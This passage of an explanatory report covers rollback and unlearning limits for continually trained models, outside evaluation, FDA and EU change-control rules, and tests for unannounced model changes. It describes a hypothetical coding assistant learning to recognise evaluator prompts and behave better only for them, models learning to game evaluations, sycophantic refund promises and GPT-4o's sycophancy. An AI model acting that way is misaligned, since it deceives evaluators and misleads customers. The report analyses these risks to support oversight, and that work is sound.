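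Rolling back a model can make adapters for individual customers stop working correctly. For example, suppose a weight is 1.0 in version 39 and 1.4 in version 55. A customer's adapter, trained on version 55, adds 0.1 to reach the 1.5 that suits that customer. On version 39, the same adapter gives 1.1. The operator has to restore an adapter that matches version 39 or train a new one. If other companies build products on the model, rolling it back can cause this problem for all of them at once. Jiang and colleagues describe updates passing from general models to industry models and then to individual applications.

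Going back to an earlier version also doesn't undo what the model has already done. The shop's assistant may have paid refunds, sent emails and cancelled orders, and a coding agent may have changed a program that customers now use. An action log that records which model version took each action lets the operator find the affected actions, but people still have to decide what to do about each one. The shop might honour promises the assistant made by mistake, to keep its customers' trust.

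Other developers may have trained their own models on the faulty version's replies. The operator cannot control those models and may not know they exist.

People may also prefer the withdrawn version. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman announced that paying users would be able to choose GPT-4o again. OpenAI was replacing an older model, not withdrawing a faulty one, but a rollback can cause the same reaction, for example among those of the shop's customers who liked the assistant that promised them refunds.

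Finally, an old checkpoint may contain something the operator has since removed deliberately. If a customer asked the shop to delete their data and an update after version 39 was meant to remove it from the model, restoring version 39 brings the data back. The operator would have to check past deletion requests before putting an old version into service.

### Why nobody can reliably cut out one lesson

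It would be simpler to keep version 55 and remove only what it learned about refunds. Machine unlearning is an attempt to do this. The operator provides examples the model should forget and examples of what it should keep, and a program adjusts the weights until the model behaves as if it had never trained on the examples it should forget.

Many of the small weight changes made by unlearning disappear when the operator compresses the model to about four bits per weight to make it cheaper to run. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, compression may round it back to 0.30. In-Cell Learning uses this rounding to guarantee that the operator can recover the original model, but after unlearning, the same rounding restores knowledge that the operator wanted to remove.

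*QUAIL* (2026) explains that changes smaller than half the distance between two levels can vanish in this way. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, even a strong unlearning step typically changes each weight by about 0.000001, while the levels are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights are evenly spread between the rounding boundaries, a change of that size moves only about one weight in 840 to a different level.

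The amount of knowledge that returns varies widely. *QUAIL* reports more than 80 percent recovery in some settings, and *Forgetting That Sticks* cites a 2025 result of up to 83 percent recovery after four-bit compression. *Forgetting That Sticks* also reports its own tests, in which knowledge came back with every method based on ordinary training, but the measured recovery was only 0.06 to 0.07.

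*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on another Llama model with 8 billion weights. Eight-bit compression did no harm, but four-bit compression brought forgotten content back. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. Larger changes to the weights would survive rounding more often, but they risk damaging other abilities. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) therefore concentrates the changes in selected layers of the model.

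*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the problem to forgetting that depends on very precise weight values, so even small rounding errors undo it. The paper's method searches for weight values where small changes matter less, and it made forgetting substantially more durable in tests.

The unlearning method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also held up fairly well under four-bit compression. After the method had removed a set of news articles, compression raised the model's score for repeating them word for word from 1.1 to 5.8 (lower is better) and its score for answering questions about them from 19.4 to 28.8. In a similar test with books, neither score rose. An operator can keep compression from restoring removed knowledge by compressing the model less heavily, but the paper notes that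 light attacks on an unlearned model can often recover the knowledge too.

These experiments remove material that the operator can list, such as articles or passages from books. The shop's faulty reward influenced 16 updates and taught the assistant a way of pleasing customers. The same conversations also taught the assistant about new products, so no set of examples contains only that habit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, warn that writing procedures into a model's weights makes them impossible to revert and lets side effects accumulate. Even if unlearning worked perfectly on lists of facts, the shop would still need a way to identify what to remove.

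### Software that also resisted rollback

Like live-trained models, ordinary software can be hard to roll back, and database changes are a common reason. Suppose a new version of the shop's website splits customers' full names into first and last names and deletes the old column. If the team restores the old program, it fails because it still looks for that column. Restoring the old database as well would lose every order placed since the change. Teams avoid this by adding the new columns first, keeping the old one up to date, and deleting it only when they are sure they won't need to go back.

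Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made a fault worse by rolling back. On August 1, 2012, it introduced new trading code that reused an old setting. A technician had failed to install the code on one of eight servers, and there the setting activated a disused function that sent large numbers of unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, engineers responded by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Incoming orders still carried the setting, so those servers began using the old function too. The firm sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. An operator that restores a model's old weights but keeps instructions written for the new ones risks the same kind of mismatch.

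On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. A developer that lets customers download its weights could have similar trouble withdrawing a version, whereas one that runs the model only on its own servers would not.

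In all three cases, teams could still get the old program or file, and the trouble came from the data, settings or machines around it. The same is largely true of a frozen model. CrowdStrike's technicians could delete one file, and a database engineer can write a program that joins the names together again. But when a model learns from live use, the changes the operator wants to remove are in the same weights as the changes it wants to keep.

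## Showing an outside evaluator or regulator what is running

When a government institute tests an AI model, its report describes the version the developer handed over. If the weights change afterwards, people use a version that no outsider has tested. Suppose an institute spends four weeks testing a model that its developer updates every five hours. The developer will have released about 134 newer versions by the end.

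### How a test report goes out of date

In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain the problem. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. The Initiative argues that these findings hold until the next version if CodeBot's weights stay fixed, but could become false within six months if it keeps learning from users who accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

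CodeBot might learn how to exploit security flaws from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might also learn to refuse less. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. Suppose 95 of every 100 who object are honest and five are attackers. All 100 are pleased when CodeBot gives in, so training on their satisfaction rewards it for helping the attackers too. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and be more careful with those than with ordinary requests. Its test results would then stay good while its behaviour elsewhere got worse.

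The essay presents these as scenarios and reports no experiment. Shao and colleagues provide some indirect support for the second. They found that models gradually became less safe as they trained on tasks the models had set themselves.

However, a model's behavior can still change when its weights are frozen. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, stored notes alone made a coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The essay leaves out stored notes and retrieved documents because they don't change the weights, which makes frozen models seem more stable than they are. A test report therefore has to identify the instructions, notes and tools that the evaluators used, as well as the weights.

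Continual updates also make it harder to assign responsibility. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both caused it. Today they can start from a version name such as GPT-4-0613, but a model that changes with every conversation has no natural boundary between versions.

### Can the Oxford proposals work?

The essay suggests four responses and describes none of them as fully developed.

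**Drift limits** would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved further. Such limits are feasible for multiple-choice decisions, where leakage certificates can already limit how many answers change outside an update's declared scope. But an overall limit can miss the changes that matter most. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a biological weapon, a model could go from refusing all of these requests to answering all of them while changing only 0.001 percent of its decisions. Regulators would need a separate limit for each dangerous subject, measured on prompts that evaluators choose. For open conversation, they would also need a measure that ignores harmless rewording.

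**Update logs** would record what the model learned in use. An operator can easily record the training data, the reward formula and the name of the person who approved each update. Jiang and colleagues recommend such logs, but when they reviewed more than 20 industrial language models, they found that companies rarely turn practices of this kind into reusable procedures.

A log of the training data also doesn't show what the model learned from it. A thumbs-up looks the same in the log whether it teaches the model to flatter or to be accurate, so logs are more useful for explaining a fault than for discovering it. Outsiders would also need to know that the operator had not altered the log later. The operator could publish a hash of each day's entries, which would reveal any later change without exposing customers' conversations.

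**Separating stable parts from learning parts** does not guarantee that safety behaviour stays the same. To keep that behaviour in weights that never change, an operator can freeze the main model and train an adapter, but the answer depends on both. If the frozen model scores refusing at 3 and complying at 1, an adapter that adds 4 to complying reverses the decision without changing any frozen weight. In-Cell Learning has the same limitation, since it preserves the released file but not the model's behaviour.

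Having a second, frozen model check requests and replies would be more practical, because evaluators could test that model by itself. They would still have to repeat the test from time to time, since the learning model might start phrasing harmful answers in ways the checker had never seen.

**Continuous certification** would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring, and regulators would see the model's behaviour as it happened. A model updated every five hours goes through 1,752 versions a year, too many for experts to spend weeks probing each one. Evaluators could test every version automatically and bring in experts at fixed intervals, or whenever an automatic result changed sharply. The developer would have to give evaluators lasting access to the weights, the training data and the update process. It would also have to keep their tests out of the training data because, according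 to the essay, a model that learns from being evaluated may learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer.

The essay also expresses the hope that researchers will learn to monitor the mechanisms behind safe behaviour. If they identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check after every update whether those features were still there. This would take less computation than trying thousands of prompts and might give a warning before the behaviour changed. The essay says that the tools do not exist yet. Even with them, a feature might survive an update while the model learned to bypass it for certain requests, so evaluators would still need to test the model's answers.

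### Approving changes in advance in the United States

Medical regulators have a more developed answer, which is to approve the procedure for changing a model along with the model itself. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan when it approves a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

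- **The planned changes.** The manufacturer describes each one, how often it expects to make it, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **The method.** This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
- **The effects.** The manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

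The guidance is not legally binding, and FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes how these plans let manufacturers update AI devices after approval, and which changes still need a new application. Healthcare Dive reports that FDA has already authorised such plans in all three of its main approval routes.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. Suppose the original version detects 90 percent of misplaced tubes, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it every month on new X-rays. The plan might require each new version's detection rate to be no more than 2 percentage points below that of either the original or the previous version, with no increase in false alarms.

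FDA asks manufacturers to compare each updated version with both the original and the version immediately before it. The comparison with the original guards against gradual drift. If the detection rate started at 90 percent and fell by 1.5 percentage points with each monthly update, every version would pass against its predecessor, but the second update, at 87 percent, would fail against the original.

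Monthly testing needs a lot of data. If two versions are equally good overall but disagree on 4 percent of misplaced tubes, the manufacturer needs about 780 X-rays of misplaced tubes for an 80 percent chance of showing that the new version is within the 2-point margin. The test would have a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly approving a version that is exactly 2 points worse. If 3 percent of X-rays show a misplaced tube, each test needs about 26,000 X-rays in total. The manufacturer could reuse the same X-rays every month, but FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep repeated use from making the results unreliable.

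If a retrained version fails a test, a manufacturer that can't resolve the failure should record the result and keep the version out of use. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for rolling back an update, but does not require a rollback procedure for every device.

The plan does not cover every improvement. If the manufacturer trained the software to find collapsed lungs as well, it would need a new application, even if the new function was just as accurate as the old one. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer makes a planned change but has to use a different method of deciding which answers are correct. It also needs a new application, because it has not followed the approved method. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA can go to court to seize the device or stop its sale.

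### Does the plan suit a model that keeps learning?

FDA's guidance covers devices that update automatically, which the agency calls continuous learning, and devices that adapt differently to each hospital. FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but warns that they are more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. The X-ray software could, for instance, retrain itself overnight and install the result only if it passed the planned tests. If its weights changed with every X-ray, there would be no time to run those tests before each change took effect.

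Identifying the version in use is also difficult. Manufacturers must give many devices a new identifying code when they release a new version, and FDA wants the labelling to describe the version that the user actually has. Manufacturers can manage this once a month, but it is much harder if every hospital has its own copy and each copy changes daily.

The law also keeps planned updates from gradually changing the standard for new devices. Manufacturers can often get a device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version that FDA approved before any planned changes can serve as the predicate. A competitor therefore has to compare its product with the original X-ray software, not the twelfth monthly update. A later version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a new application.

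FDA's approach works best when a device has one narrow task and a measurable error rate. A medical chatbot has neither, and its manufacturer may have built it on another company's language model. On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no new requirements, and the comment period runs until October 19. The discussion paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

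National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a supplier may update its model after the device is on sale. The device could then behave differently even if the manufacturer followed its own change plan exactly. Other countries may soon face the same problem, since an international forum of medical regulators has published its own guidance on change plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes this guidance as an attempt to harmonise the rules.

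### The European exemption

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk. The provider (the company responsible for the system) needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

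Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. It is unclear whether software that its manufacturer retrains once a month "continues to learn" in this sense. The answer may make little difference, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned at the initial assessment.

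The table follows the X-ray software through both systems.

| What happens | United States, with an approved plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained version passes all the planned tests | The manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling and keeps a record | The manufacturer releases it without a new assessment |
| A retrained version fails a planned test | The manufacturer records the failure and does not release it | The exemption does not cover it if passing the test was part of the documented change |
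| The manufacturer adds detection of collapsed lungs | New application | New assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |
| The manufacturer changes how it decides which test answers are correct | New application | New assessment if the unplanned change affects compliance |

The American route has much more detailed instructions. The European exemption is one sentence of the Act, which does not specify how many X-rays the manufacturer must test or which earlier version it must compare against. The exemption also applies only to the AI Act. EU medical device law has separate rules on changes to approved devices, so the manufacturer may need approval for an update that the AI Act would allow.

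The EU rules are also not yet in force for this software. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which include most diagnostic software.

Both systems need evidence that an update changed only what the manufacturer said it would. Usama and Qadir knew of no earlier method that could provide such evidence for language models. Their certificates could provide some of it, but neither law requires them.

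### When a general-purpose model needs new tests

A model such as GPT-4o has no single medical purpose, so its developer can't list every planned change the way the X-ray manufacturer can. The rules for these models instead describe events that should lead to a new evaluation.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires developers that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think this explanation no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update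 the reports for their own most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

This works well for a large update but less well for many small ones. With a five-hour cycle, each update may look too minor to require a new report, and the developer could release 876 versions before the six-month deadline. A limit on drift from the last evaluated version would solve this problem because it would apply to the updates' combined change.

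Developers' own frameworks have used similar triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had used four times as much effective computing power as the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements from further training had accumulated. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, along with smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability.

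The problem with OpenAI's trigger is that the company has to test an update to find out whether its gains are unexpectedly large. Both frameworks also focused on what a model can do. GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025 without gaining any dangerous new ability, and CodeBot could become more willing to write malware without becoming better at it. A trigger based on capability would miss both changes, so developers also need triggers based on behaviour, such as a fall in the refusal rate.

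### How customers can detect an unannounced change

A business that rents a model usually can't inspect the weights, but it can ask for a fixed version. Many developers offer both a general model name, which always refers to the latest version, and dated names such as GPT-4-0613. Choosing a dated name, called pinning, gives the business time to test a new version before switching, although developers eventually withdraw old ones.

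A customer who pins a model version has to trust the provider, because the customer can't see which file the server loads. Even when the version is unchanged, server faults can change the answers, as they did with Claude in August 2025. To check the service independently, a customer has to compare its answers over time.

One way to check which model is running is model equality testing, a statistical test of whether two models are the same. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. If the weights are not public, the customer can instead compare the service's current answers with answers saved from it earlier.

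Suppose the reference answers yes to a question 70 percent of the time and no 30 percent of the time, and the service now gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the reference match with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the service match with a probability of 0.50, and so do one from each. The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third:

0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

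If the two models gave each answer equally often, the result would be 0. Even then, samples of their answers would differ by chance, so the customer mixes all the answers together, divides them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation. Doing this many times shows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) developed tests of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* and used one to audit 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. This doesn't prove that those companies had retrained the models, since compressing the weights to save money can also change the answers. In trials with known changes, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent with an average of ten answers per prompt, so it typically missed nearly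 a quarter of those changes.

A customer can detect smaller changes if the service also reports the probability of each word the model might have chosen. Suppose an update lowers the probability that the model answers yes from 70 to 69 percent. A customer who only counts answers would need about 33,000 from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the service reports the probabilities, and they vary by about half a percentage point from one request to the next, four readings before and four after are enough. Each reading takes only one word of output, so the customer can repeat the check every hour. Some services don't report these probabilities, however.

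### False alarms

A test that allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would flag one or two services in an audit of 31, even if all of them were running the right model. A customer who ran the same test on one service every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. To average one false alarm in 20 years of daily tests, the customer would have to set the false alarm rate for each test at about 0.014 percent, and would then need nearly three times as many answers to detect the same change.

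Stricter thresholds don't remove false alarms caused by the servers. If the operator moves the same weights to different chips, rounding can shift the probabilities slightly, and a sensitive enough test will report a change. Comparing individual chat replies is even less reliable. Usama and Qadir found that the substance of replies often changes when an unchanged model runs again, so a customer who treated every changed reply as a sign of new weights would get constant false alarms.

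Customers can reduce the problem by measuring how much the service varies during a period when the operator confirms that nothing has changed, then investigating only differences clearly larger than that. This makes small updates harder to detect, and the baseline is reliable only if the operator's confirmation is true. An outside auditor with access to the servers could measure a better baseline by running the approved weights on the operator's machines.

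Equality tests are also of little use when the operator openly updates the model. Usama and Qadir point out that every useful update changes the model, so the test would reject all of them. A customer of a pinned model can use the test to detect a change, but not to find out whether the new answers are worse. For that, the customer needs tests based on its own work. A hospital, for example, could keep a set of X-rays with known diagnoses and run them through the software every week. It should send them in the same way as its ordinary X-rays, because an operator that recognised the test could run the approved version for it and a different version for all other requests.
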